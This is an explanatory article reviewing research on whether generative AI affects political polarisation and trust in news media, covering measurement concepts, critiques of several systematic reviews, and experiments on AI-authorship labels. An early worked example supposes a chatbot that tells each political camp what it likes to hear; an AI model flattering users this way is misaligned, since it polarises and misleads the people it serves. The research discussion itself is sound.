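# Effects of generative AI on political polarisation and public trust in the media: what systematic reviews find

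## Polarisation, media trust and the ways AI could change them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its best-known kind, the large language model (LLM), produces text and is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Political campaigns now use generative AI to make images, journalists use it to draft articles, and readers ask chatbots about the day's news. Other AI systems choose the order of posts on social media but don't generate content. Researchers want to know whether any of these systems drive political camps apart or change how much people trust news organisations. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers define and measure polarisation and trust.

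### Issue and affective polarisation

Issue polarisation, often called ideological polarisation, is the distance between political camps in their views on policy. Affective polarisation is how much more people dislike the opposing camp than their own. Either can grow without the other. For example, two parties may converge on tax policy while their supporters grow to dislike each other more.

Surveys measure issue polarisation by asking people either to place themselves on a left-right scale or to say how strongly they support a given policy. The same person can count as moderate on the first measure and polarised on the second. *The role of (social) media in political polarization*, a review of 94 articles, gives the example of someone who leans slightly left but holds a fierce opinion on abortion.

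A researcher can use the answers to calculate how far apart the party averages are, or how far people are from the midpoint of the scale. Distance from the midpoint measures how extreme people are and can be calculated for one party alone. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) use the term attitude polarisation for extremity on contested issues. They distinguish it from perceived issue polarisation, which is how far apart people believe the parties are. In their experiment, each participant rated a policy statement and then estimated how strongly Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Correcting people who overestimate the divide lowers perceived polarisation even if nobody changes their opinion.

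An example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose Democrats average 70 and Republicans 30 on a 0-to-100 scale of support for a carbon tax. One chatbot argues for the tax with everyone and raises everyone's support by 10 points. Another tells users what their own side likes to hear, which raises Democrats' support by 10 points and lowers Republicans' by 10.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between averages | Average distance from midpoint |
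|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Each camp moves outwards by 10 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

The last column assumes that the camps are equal in size and that every member holds the camp's average view. The chatbot that argues for the tax persuades people without widening the gap between the camps, while the one that flatters each side polarises them. A study that recruited only Democrats could not distinguish the two chatbots, because the Democrats' distance from the midpoint grows from 20 to 30 points in both cases. Evidence that AI persuades people is therefore not enough to show that it polarises them. But a message can polarise people if it persuades only one camp. If the argument for the tax had moved Democrats to 80 and left Republicans at 30, the gap would have grown to 50, even though everyone heard the same message.

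Party averages can also move apart without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose ten voters are at 70 on an opinion scale and ten are at 30. If each party has seven voters from its own end of the scale and three from the other, the averages are 58 and 42, a gap of 16 points. If those three voters in each party then switch parties, the averages become 70 and 30, a gap of 40. Political scientists call this sorting, and they disagree about whether it counts as polarisation. Mehlhaff counts it in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, which defines polarisation by agreement within groups as well as distance between them. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, describes another school, which looks for a public gathered at the two ends of the scale with few people in between. By that standard, the twenty voters are no more polarised after the switch. Sorting hardly matters in an afternoon-long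 experiment, but it can mislead anyone comparing one election with the next.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people how warmly they feel towards a person or group. In the wording that Fiorina (2024) reproduces in *What About Affective Polarization?*, ratings above 50 degrees mean warm and favourable feelings, ratings below 50 mean unfavourable ones, and 50 means neither. The polarisation score is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Someone who gives 80 to her own party and 25 to its rival scores 55. If a conversation with a chatbot raises her rating of the rival party to 35, her score falls to 45. Her score also falls to 45 if the conversation instead lowers her rating of her own party to 70, so readers of such studies need both ratings as well as the difference to tell these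 cases apart.

The subtraction suits the United States, which has two large parties. In a country with many parties, a researcher must first decide which of them make up the opposing camp. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* examines this problem in the Low Countries. Some researchers instead ask people how comfortable they would be socialising with supporters of the other party, or whether they think those supporters are intelligent, patriotic or selfish. Researchers disagree about how much real hostility any of these answers capture.

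### Trust in the media, in a message and in AI

Most readers cannot check most news for themselves, such as what was said in a cabinet meeting or how many people died in an earthquake, so they rely on others to report it. Fawzi, Steindl and colleagues (2021), in *Concepts, causes and consequences of trust in news media*, build on this dependence to define media trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the media, expecting the media to serve that person well or meet society's demands. Such trust applies to reports the person has not yet read. People can trust the news media in general, a medium such as television or newspapers, a single outlet or one journalist, and those who say they distrust "the media" may still rely on the same newspaper every morning.

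Message credibility is how believable a reader finds one particular item, which makes it narrower than media trust. *Measuring message credibility* proposes measuring it by asking readers how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe the content. Readers may doubt one story in a newspaper they are loyal to, or accept the football results in a tabloid they despise. So an experiment may show that a notice about AI makes an article less believable without showing that readers trust the newspaper less. To test that, researchers would need to ask readers about the newspaper itself, and preferably about its next article too.

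Trust in AI is a separate attitude from trust in the media. A person may distrust journalists but believe everything a chatbot says, or may value a newspaper more because they distrust chatbots. Kim and colleagues asked participants about their trust in AI before and after they talked to a chatbot, alongside questions about parties and policies. Researchers have not always distinguished these ideas. In *Conceptualizations and Operationalizations of News Media Trust across Time and Borders*, Liu, Boukes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 623 publications on trust in news and related concepts and found many different definitions and survey questions, which makes it risky to compare figures from different studies.

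Trust serves readers well when the outlet deserves it, so low trust is not always a mistake. If a newspaper starts to publish AI-written articles that nobody has checked, readers are right to trust it less. Krings (2026), in *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation*, quotes the researcher Tamar Wilner, who calls trust "a double-edged sword" because even outlets that are usually reliable make mistakes, some of them hurtful. Forgers can also exploit trust. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, studied false WhatsApp messages that carried the BBC News name, a trick that depends on the BBC's good reputation.

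The kind of doubt people have about the media matters as well as the amount. *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes scepticism from cynicism. Sceptics notice that journalists exaggerate or dwell on bad news, and may check a second source, but they tolerate such faults as long as they remain exceptions. They can still trust the media a good deal. Cynics believe that the media mean to manipulate the public and conspire with politicians, and they reject the news altogether.

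Suppose readers rate true stories 70 out of 100 for believability and false ones 40. If a warning about AI fakes lowers both ratings by 10 points, readers become more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. They do get better at it if the warning takes 10 points off the false stories alone, though average belief in the news falls in both cases.

### Six routes from AI to polarisation and trust

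The proposed ways AI could change polarisation and media trust involve either generated or curated content. Generated content is an article, picture or reply that an AI system has produced. Curated content already exists, usually because a person made it, and the software only decides who sees it and in what order. The two often occur together, as when a feed shows an AI-made video to a million people, but they are different causes, and evidence about one does not settle questions about the other.

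People worry most about falsehoods made with AI. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered by AI, of something that did not happen. LLMs can also write false articles in any style and in large numbers. A fake clip of a politician insulting the other side's voters could increase hostility between the sides. A fake with a broadcaster's logo could reduce trust in the broadcaster once people learn that they were fooled.

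People can come to doubt genuine material even when no fake has deceived them. Once they know that AI can imitate a voice, they may disbelieve a real recording, and a politician embarrassed by a real recording can claim that AI made it. If each camp dismisses whatever hurts its own side, the camps lose the facts they had in common. Journalists also lose the ability to convince people with their best evidence.

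Newsrooms' own use of AI could change trust even when what they publish is accurate. Editors use these tools to transcribe interviews, translate, suggest headlines and sometimes write whole articles. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, describe worries that this erodes journalists' authority and independence and spreads misinformation, and calls for news organisations to tell their audiences when they use AI. An outlet may lose trust if it labels items that AI made or helped to make, but it risks losing more if it doesn't and readers find out.

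In a political conversation, a chatbot that agrees with its user may confirm and harden the user's opinions, while one that disagrees may persuade the user or annoy them into holding their opinions more firmly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on surprise. People expect supporters of their own party to agree with them and supporters of the other party to disagree, so a chatbot that plays a supporter of either party and defies that expectation might loosen the link between party and opinion. Kim and colleagues instructed their chatbots to adopt a party and a position, whereas an ordinary assistant does so only when asked.

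AI summaries give readers an answer in place of the articles behind it. A search engine or assistant chooses several reports and condenses them into a paragraph, so it both curates and generates content. A summary may get a fact wrong and attribute the error to a named newspaper, which then takes the blame for something it never printed. It may also leave out one side's case. Readers who stop visiting news sites have less direct experience on which to base trust in any of them.

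An algorithmic feed is a form of curation in which software orders posts by predicted engagement rather than by time. The software estimates how likely the user is to like, answer, share or linger over each post, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. If angry posts about opponents draw more replies, they rank higher, and users see more of them than they would in a chronological feed. *The role of (social) media in political polarization* calls this kind of exposure pre-selective because the choice is outside the viewer's control, whereas in selective exposure viewers choose what to read. On real platforms the two kinds of exposure influence each other, because the software learns its predictions from users' earlier choices.

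### Terms from reviews and experiments

A systematic review is a survey of research that finds and selects studies by stated rules, so that others can check or repeat the search. *The role of (social) media in political polarization* used three search words in one database, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2020. It included only quantitative, peer-reviewed articles that were mainly about media and polarisation, and 94 of 751 articles met these criteria. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied, usually without judging the studies' quality or combining their results.

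A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. This makes sense only when the studies measured much the same thing. The review of 94 articles did not include a meta-analysis because its studies measured polarisation in too many ways.

Under random assignment, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment probably caused the difference. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) randomly assigned participants to spend five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican or with one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Participants rated the opposing camp on a feeling thermometer before and after. A survey that questions people only once doesn't provide this kind of evidence about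 cause. Fawzi and colleagues point out that research on media trust relies mostly on such surveys, and that researchers often decide from theory, not data, whether something causes trust or results from it.

Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect or examine the data. Readers can then tell a planned test from a pattern noticed later. Kim and colleagues preregistered their experiment and marked one comparison as exploratory because it was not in the plan.

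Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how much answers vary between people. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one SD of the average. If thermometer ratings have an SD of 25 points, a treatment that raises them by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. On a question with an SD of 10 points, the same 5-point rise would be an effect of 0.5 SD.

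## What systematic reviews of AI, disinformation and democracy conclude

Reviewers of research on AI, disinformation, journalism and democracy tend to conclude that AI endangers trust in the media, and some add that it polarises voters. They offer little direct evidence for either conclusion. Much of the research they collected is about software for detecting false posts, journalists' opinions of AI, or the regulation of elections and platforms.

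### What the reviewers searched for

Grub and Humprecht (2025), in *Defining the Role(s) of AI in Disinformation Research*, asked how researchers have understood and studied AI's role in spreading and detecting online disinformation, meaning falsehoods shared to deceive. They searched Web of Science and its theses database, Google Scholar, and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for work from January 2005 to April 2024. They defined AI broadly, so their review covers generative AI, social bots (automated accounts that imitate people), and software that tries to spot bots and false posts.

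Two scoping reviews focus on generative AI. Park and Nan (2025), in *Generative AI and misinformation*, collected 24 empirical studies, with particular attention to LLMs. They cover misinformation, which includes false claims that people share in good faith. López-Borrull and Lopezosa (2025), in *Mapping the Impact of Generative AI on Disinformation*, examined how generative AI affects the creation, spread and correction of disinformation. They searched only Scopus, in November 2024, updated the search on 21 December, and kept 64 of 224 documents.

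Other reviews focus on democracy. In *Democracy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Winata and Zumita aimed to map the research on AI and democracy. They, too, searched only Scopus, and kept 21 of the 862 articles they initially found. Safarpour's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* covers a decade of research on subjects such as elections, political communication and citizen participation. Safarpour says AI could increase civic engagement and make government more efficient, and lists misinformation, surveillance and algorithmic bias among the concerns.

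The reviews of journalism are more closely related to media trust. Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, asked how generative AI changes the way journalists gather, produce, verify and distribute news, and what this means for disinformation. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for English-language work from 2021 to 2025, added 39 recent conference papers, preprints and reports, and reviewed 127 publications in total. This review and Grub and Humprecht's were both published on 18 November 2025 (Annenberg Press, *International Journal of Communication Publishes a Special Section on Generative AI*, 2025). Cervi, Catanzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Hype*, searched the same two databases and reviewed 203 works from 2020 to 2024 to find trends and gaps in research on AI and journalism.

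### The 123 studies in the main disinformation review

Grub and Humprecht searched databases for words for falsehood, such as "disinformation", "fake news" and "propaganda", paired with words for AI, such as "machine learning", "deep fakes" and "bots". The search returned 1,351 records, of which 1,084 remained after the reviewers removed duplicates (with the help of ChatGPT), works in other languages and works without peer review. They rejected 820 of these based on their abstracts and could not obtain another four. They read the other 260 articles in full and kept 89. Of the 171 they rejected at this stage, 145 were excluded because they did not deal with disinformation. The reviewers found that many authors use the term as a buzzword.

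They then searched the reference lists of the articles they had found and later works that cited those articles. This turned up 4,370 more articles, of which 34 met their criteria, bringing the total to 123.

Of these, 74 train or test statistical models, mostly for detecting disinformation. Researchers typically take posts already marked as true or false, train a model on some of them and report how often it classifies the rest correctly. The best-performing kinds of model had an average accuracy of about 0.9. Accuracy does not measure how false posts affect readers. Few researchers tested their models on outside data or in everyday use.

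Only 25 of the papers are empirical studies of the real-world impact of AI-driven disinformation, including ten on deepfakes and five on how bots spread material. The rest are conceptual papers (11), reviews (9) and simulations (5). The article's category counts add up to 124, one more than the sample, and the article does not explain the difference.

The studies come from 37 countries, with 65 from the Global North and 58 from the Global South, which the reviewers take to include Singapore. Only three come from Africa and three from South America. Detection is the subject of 45 of the Southern studies and 34 of the Northern ones, which leaves 13 Southern studies on anything else, compared with 31 Northern ones. Authors in both groups concentrate on events in the United States, and few compare countries. Party systems and news media differ so much between countries that American findings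 on polarisation and trust in the media may not hold in a country with eight parties and a strong public broadcaster.

English also dominates the data. Grub and Humprecht count 58 studies that use English-language data and five that use Arabic. Bengali, French and Indonesian appear in three studies each, German and Urdu in two each, and 13 other languages in one each. The reviewers accept that including only publications in English may have skewed these figures.

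Forty studies use data from Twitter, now X, compared with ten for Facebook, four for YouTube and two for Instagram. This is probably for convenience, since many detection models rely on public collections of tweets. Ninety studies analyse text alone and only eight analyse images or video alone, although much of the public worry concerns fake video and audio.

### Conclusions about trust

Grub and Humprecht report mixed findings on deepfakes and warn against generalising from them. Among the studies they cite, Vaccari and Chadwick found in 2020 that deepfakes did not directly mislead people but left them less certain about what was true on social media. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou found that exposure to deepfakes lowers trust in audiovisual media, and Hameleers and colleagues found that people consider deepfakes no more credible or persuasive than false text.

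Each of these findings comes from a single study, and none is about trust in news organisations. Someone who has become wary of video in general may trust the BBC as much as before, or more, if she thinks its editors check their footage. The title of the Weikmann study refers to people who fell for a deepfake, a narrower group than everyone who sees one.

The evidence on credibility is less settled than the summary suggests. Elsewhere in the same article, Grub and Humprecht cite an experiment by Lee and Shin in which more vivid fakes, such as deepfake videos, were both more credible and more engaging. They do not try to reconcile this with the result from Hameleers and colleagues. The two teams may have used different videos, audiences or questions, but the review does not give the effect sizes or question wording a reader would need to judge.

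Park and Nan state in their abstract that exposure to AI-generated misinformation reduces trust and influences decisions, without specifying what people trust less. It could equally be newspapers, AI, strangers' posts or a single false article. They also conclude that LLMs can write highly convincing misinformation, often by playing on readers' biases and ideological leanings. LLMs can also detect false claims, and the corrections they tailor to the individual seem to work.

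Mattis and de Vreese reach the clearest conclusion for journalism, which is that readers generally want newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure seems to lower trust in the labelled news. They cite two experimental papers for this, one of which is their own preprint with a colleague. The finding is more about message credibility than about trust in the media.

Mattis and de Vreese also name declining audience trust as one of four risks that generative AI creates for journalism. The others are the loss of editorial control, poorer journalism and greater economic pressure. They present these as possibilities and say that many are only beginning to materialise. They argue that AI-made falsehoods could make people doubt online information in general, and that this doubt could then extend to professional journalism. The claim that doubt would spread to journalism needs separate evidence,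 because people who distrust what they see elsewhere might turn to established outlets instead.

Cervi and colleagues treat audience trust mainly as a gap in the research. The most relevant result they discuss comes from a cross-national study by Blassnig and colleagues, in which people who were more aware that algorithms filter their news trusted news outlets less. This is an association that could run in either direction, since people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to notice or suspect that software is choosing its stories. The result concerns news curated by algorithms, not articles written by AI.

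López-Borrull and Lopezosa make the broadest claim, writing that deepfakes could have devastating consequences for public trust and that politicians can now dismiss authentic recordings as fakes. The mechanism is plausible, but the review contains no figures on how often politicians do this, whether voters believe them, or what happens to trust in the journalists who published the recordings.

### Conclusions about polarisation

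The reviews cover polarisation even less. Grub and Humprecht mention it in their introduction as something disinformation might cause, but report no findings on it. López-Borrull and Lopezosa cite two articles for the view that disinformation can foster polarisation, but this view concerns disinformation in general, whether or not AI produced it.

Mattis and de Vreese discuss the related danger that, if newsrooms use AI to tailor the news closely to each reader, people may end up knowing about different events and disagreeing about which issues matter. This could make political argument harder, but it differs from both issue and affective polarisation. Two readers might follow different news and still hold the same views on taxation, or dislike each other's parties no more than before.

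Winata and Zumita make the strongest statements. They list polarisation among the risks of AI in their abstract, and they write in the review itself that AI reinforces echo chambers and polarisation and so encourages social fragmentation, radicalism and political violence. Their source for this is Burton's 2023 article on "algorithmic extremism", which they place in a group of articles whose methods they describe as primarily conceptual and theoretical.

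Later they repeat the claim that AI contributes to polarisation and violence, citing three other articles. One is about climate change and technocracy. Another compares the sources that AI-powered search engines use for political news in five languages, and the last examines what people in the United States and Taiwan think about regulating AI in election campaigns. Their subjects suggest that none of the three set out to measure polarisation, but a reader who saw only the sentence citing them might assume that each provides evidence for the claim.

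*The role of (social) media in political polarization*, the review of 94 articles, did examine polarisation, but its search ended more than two years before ChatGPT launched.

### How many studies measured either outcome

The reviewers did not classify studies by whether each one measured polarisation or media trust, so it is hard to judge how much evidence supports these conclusions.

| Review | Period covered | Studies included | Number measuring polarisation | Number measuring media trust | What the authors count instead |
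|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grub and Humprecht | January 2005 to April 2024 | 123 | Not stated | Not stated | Type of study, role of AI, region, language, platform |
| Park and Nan | Not stated in the abstract | 24 | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Total only, in the abstract |
| López-Borrull and Lopezosa | 2021 to December 2024 | 64 | Not stated | Not stated | Topic |
| Winata and Zumita | 2016 to 2026 | 21 | Not stated | Not stated | Theme |
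| Mattis and de Vreese | 2021 to 2025 | 127 | Not stated | Not stated | Line of research, method |
| Cervi and colleagues | 2020 to 2024 | 203 | Not stated | Not stated | Year, region, journal, method |

Some of the other counts do set an upper limit. In Grub and Humprecht's sample, no more than 25 studies measured the real-world impact of AI-driven disinformation, and those on deepfakes dealt mainly with the credibility of news, people's confidence in their ability to cope with fakes, and awareness of the technology. Cervi and colleagues found 16 experiments among their 203 works (8 per cent), far fewer than surveys (44), interviews (43) or content analyses (42). Even if all 16 experiments had measured media trust, which is unlikely, more than nine-tenths of the research could not show by random assignment that AI had changed it.

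### What PRISMA does and does not guarantee

Several of these reviewers say they followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of 27 items that reviewers should report, such as where they searched, what they looked for and how they decided which studies to include. It comes with a template for a flow diagram that shows how many records the reviewers found, how many they discarded at each stage, and why. Grub and Humprecht used the current version, from 2020, as did Winata and Zumita, while Cervi and colleagues cite the 2009 version. López-Borrull and Lopezosa used a different framework, SALSA, which divides a review into search, appraisal, synthesis and analysis.

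The PRISMA checklist makes a review easier to check. Grub and Humprecht's flow diagram, for example, shows that they discarded 145 articles at the last stage because they were not about disinformation, so readers can judge whether that was too strict. But PRISMA is a standard for reporting, and a review can meet it while using a weak method. For instance, reviewers can satisfy the item on registration either by saying where they registered the review or by stating that they did not register it.

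Molla and Ahsan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Journalism*, illustrate the difference. They followed PRISMA 2020 and reported each step. Their search of Scopus and Web of Science on 2 July 2025 returned 1,840 records. They kept only peer-reviewed journal articles in English that were free to read online, which left 352 records before they removed duplicates, and they analysed 72 articles. The free-access requirement may have excluded good studies, because whether a publisher charges for an article has no bearing on the quality of its findings. Following PRISMA let readers see this restriction but did not correct for it.

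The checklist also does not improve the studies inside a review. If 20 authors speculate that AI will polarise voters, a reviewer can find all 20 papers with a faultless search and still have no measurement of polarisation. For that reason, reviewers in medicine and psychology usually assess each study separately for risk of bias. They check, for instance, whether researchers assigned treatments at random, how many participants dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every planned outcome.

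### A worked case: 21 articles on AI and democracy

Winata and Zumita's review follows the PRISMA stages but provides weak support for its conclusions, partly because of how they searched. They used only Scopus and included only journals in the top quarter of their field. Their search string combined "Artificial Intelligent" or "AI" with "Democracy", "Election", "Law" and "Policy". The first phrase is a mistake for "artificial intelligence", and if they typed it as printed, the search could have missed articles that spell out the term and never abbreviate it.

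The other four words matter more, because an experiment on whether a deepfake makes viewers trust television news less has no particular reason to mention law or policy. The string also contains none of the words "disinformation", "deepfake", "trust", "media" or "polarisation". It suits a review of election law. The methods section describes the aim as tracing the use of AI in elections and its urgency in Indonesia, which is much narrower than the subject in the title.

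The resulting sample is lopsided. Eight of the 21 articles come from *Telecommunications Policy*, and the rest come from six other journals. None comes from *Media Psychology*, *Social Media + Society* or *The International Journal of Press/Politics*, which published the deepfake studies that Grub and Humprecht rely on for their findings about credibility and trust. Yet the sample includes three articles whose titles do not mention AI: one on internet voting and turnout in Russia's 2024 presidential election, one on the constitutional law of fair elections in Bangladesh, and one on the role of social media in the fall of the Bangladeshi government.

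Winata and Zumita state that they neither registered their review nor wrote a protocol, which is a plan that sets out the search and the criteria in advance. Without a protocol, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers changed their criteria after seeing the search results. It is also unclear what search produced the initial 862 articles, because the reviewers write that applying the search string reduced these to 138.

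The reviewers assessed the articles against six criteria. Four concern relevance, for example to AI in elections or to regulation, and two concern the clarity of the article's aim and method. None covers sample size, random assignment or the suitability of a measure. The reviewers also argue that publication in highly ranked journals strengthens confidence in the evidence, but such journals publish theoretical essays as well as experiments. The variables they list for data extraction are a number, the year, author, title and journal. A table of these variables cannot show which studies measured trust or polarisation.

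The article counts in the results are also inconsistent. Winata and Zumita first divide the articles into three themes of five, seven and nine articles, for a total of 21, but their detailed descriptions of the same themes include five, six and seven, for a total of 18.

The journal *F1000Research* publishes articles before peer review. It posted this review on 22 June 2026, and the article was still marked "awaiting peer review" in July. Reviewers may since have asked for changes. This version is a useful guide to a small body of writing on policy and political theory, but it cannot support a claim that AI has increased polarisation.

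### Weaknesses the other reviews share

Age is the most obvious limitation. Grub and Humprecht stopped searching in April 2024, 17 months after the launch of ChatGPT, and published their review 19 months later. No study in their sample could have tested a model released after the search. Research was also growing quickly. Cervi and colleagues, whose own review stops at the end of 2024, counted 155 per cent more articles on AI and journalism that year than in 2023. Grub and Humprecht's citation search made the problem slightly worse because it required a minimum number of citations, which recent articles have had less time to collect.

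The teams differed in how carefully they selected studies. Cervi and colleagues had two researchers screen titles and abstracts independently, with a third to settle any disagreements. Grub and Humprecht tested their agreement on 50 abstracts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the full articles, two people coded a tenth of the sample together and then divided the rest between them. They did not calculate agreement at this stage because many of the codes were open-ended. Mattis and de Vreese let the lead author judge relevance. They do not claim complete coverage and say they wanted to identify the main lines of research.

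López-Borrull and Lopezosa's review contains errors that make its counts difficult to use. Their table of topics gives nine articles on deepfakes but lists 16, the same 16 it lists under political disinformation. It gives 13 on journalism but lists six. They also required their search terms to appear in an article's title, which excludes relevant work with less literal titles and includes some irrelevant work. For example, in one article they cite on political disinformation, researchers used AI to analyse Donald Trump's tweets, and nothing in the title suggests that they studied the effects of AI on anyone.

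Most of these reviewers also treat strong and weak studies equally. Grub and Humprecht included a section on quality in their coding scheme, but they report no ratings and do not give better studies more weight. A narrative review can describe a large preregistered experiment and a small survey in one clause each, so the reader cannot tell which is which.

Agreement among the reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same works and so their conclusions are not fully independent. The reviews by Grub and Humprecht and by López-Borrull and Lopezosa each use the deepfake study by Weikmann and colleagues to support a point about trust. Both reviews also cite Łabuz and Nehring's article on deepfakes in the election campaigns of 2023. The reviews by Mattis and de Vreese and by Cervi and colleagues both rely on interviews and newsroom studies by Cools and Diakopoulos,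 among others.

A meta-analysis could improve on this by counting each experiment once and giving more weight to more precise ones. Winata and Zumita acknowledge that they did not attempt one, and Cervi and colleagues chose a narrative summary because the studies they reviewed differed too much in design and outcome. Experiments on AI labels are more alike, and researchers have combined their results in a meta-analysis.

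## Experiments on news labelled as made by AI

Readers find news slightly less credible when it is labelled as made wholly or partly by AI, according to a meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park (2026) in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. They combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies that compared news attributed to AI with news attributed to a human. The drop was small but statistically significant for both message credibility and source credibility, which is how believable readers find whoever produced the item.

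Kim, Lee and Park also tested three factors that might change the size of the penalty. The first was how value-laden the topic is, since readers might accept a machine's account of a football match but not of a debate on abortion. The second was source orientation, which is roughly how much attention readers pay to who is speaking. The third was who had actually written the text, regardless of the label. The results for topic and source orientation were in the direction the researchers expected, but could be due to chance. Only actual authorship made a statistically significant difference, and the penalty was larger when a human had written the article without AI.

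Readers may be reacting to the writing as well as the label. If a machine-written article reads flatly, people may find it less credible even when they think a journalist wrote it, so an AI label would lower its rating less than that of a well-written human article. But the studies that used human texts may also have differed from the rest in country, year or subject, because nobody assigned texts to studies at random.

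Wang and Huang's (2024) meta-analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small penalty on credibility. It found no overall effect on news evaluations, which were analysed separately. However, evaluations did fall when a machine had really written the text, the opposite of the pattern Kim, Lee and Park found for credibility. They also fell for social and political topics, compared with environmental ones. The two meta-analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because the outcomes differ, but neither settles how real authorship matters.

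### Separating the label from the text

AI-written news can differ from a journalist's work both in its wording and in what readers believe about its author. Researchers can separate the two by giving everyone the same text and changing only the label, or by giving people different texts without naming an author. An earlier meta-analysis, Graefe and Bohlken's *Automated Journalism* (2020), sorted the evidence from 12 studies with 4,473 participants in this way.

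| What participants see | What differs between groups | What the comparison isolates | Credibility in Graefe and Bohlken's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, with either a journalist or an algorithm named as author | The label | The effect of believing that a machine wrote it | 0.5 SD higher for the journalist |
| A human text or a machine text, with no author named | The text | The effect of the writing | No difference |
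| A human text or a machine text, each with a truthful label | Both | Neither | 0.5 SD higher for the machine |

The comparison with identical texts isolates the effect of the label. In the last row, the articles differed as well as the labels, so the result may reflect better automated articles rather than a preference for news that readers know is automated.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the comparisons with truthful labels, Graefe and Bohlken report that human-written news was 5.1 SDs more readable. That gap is hard to believe, because most of the studies used five-point scales, on which answers can differ by at most 4 points and often have an SD of about one point. All 12 studies predate ChatGPT and concern software that turns structured data, such as match results or company earnings, into short reports.

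### Headlines with and without labels

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) varied both the text and the label of headlines in one experiment. They took 16 news stories, half true and half false, and had ChatGPT write a second version of each headline. Just under 2,000 Americans each saw one version of every story and rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them.

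The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw no labels, and another saw the words "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI headline. In two other groups the labelling was imperfect, as it would be on a real platform. Both saw AI labels on only half the AI headlines, and one also saw them on half the human headlines. The fifth group saw false headlines marked as false, but no AI labels.

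Participants who saw labels on every AI headline rated those headlines 0.21 points less accurate on a six-point scale than participants who saw them without labels. They were also 0.12 points less willing to share them, though chance could explain this difference. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, so the label made people more doubtful without helping them tell true from false. Labelling false headlines as false had about three times the effect, and Altay and Gilardi recommend that platforms label false AI content as false rather than only as AI-generated.

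At least for headlines, an AI label lowered ratings about as much when a human had written the text as when AI had. This tests the effect of real authorship more directly than a comparison across studies, because the same experiment included both kinds of text. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, a difference about as large as the drop caused by the label.

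Altay and Gilardi then recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to find out what readers think such a label means, which brought the total across the two experiments to 4,976. Some participants saw labels with no explanation. Others first read one of three definitions:

- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
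- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

There was no detectable penalty for labelled headlines, compared with unlabelled ones, when the definition limited AI's role to style or a first draft. When the definition said that AI had done everything, there was a penalty about as large as when participants had no definition. Readers seem to assume that "AI-generated" means that no journalist was involved, but large news organisations seldom use AI that way.

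*New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, from Florida State University, describes a study by Merle, Krueger and Schneider in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Participants' knowledge of AI affected their judgements less than the researchers had expected.

### Political news, sharing and persuasion

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers in the Netherlands object more to AI authorship when the news is political. They used one headline about a private donation to the national museum and another about rising immigration, and named either a human journalist or AI as the author. Participants found the AI author less credible on both topics, and the difference was no larger for immigration. The page named no outlet, so the ratings are weak evidence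 about trust in a news organisation.

Participants were less willing to share the immigration story, or to talk about it with friends and family, when AI was named as the author. The label did not have this effect for the museum story. If this holds more widely, labels could slow the spread of AI-written political news, whether true or false.

That result needs repeating in a larger sample. Morosoli and colleagues analysed answers from 207 people, about 50 for each combination of topic and label, after excluding 79 of the original 286 for careless or outlying answers. When asked whether a human had written the article, only about 44 per cent of participants who saw the AI label and 37 per cent of those who saw the journalist label answered correctly. Many of the others said they did not know. Because the study used only one headline per topic, the difference could also be due to something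 about the immigration story other than its politics.

Park and Molla likewise found that labelling news as made by AI lowered its credibility in every subject area they tested, although the label's effects on readability and newsworthiness varied by subject. Overall, there is only weak evidence that politics makes the loss of credibility larger.

A message that people rate as less credible may still be just as persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with AI-written messages about public policy, which are closer to campaign material than to news. The researchers attributed the messages to an AI or to a human expert, or named no author. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the AI label had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's opinions, how accurate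 people thought they were, or how willing people were to share them. Yet 92 per cent of participants said they believed the label.

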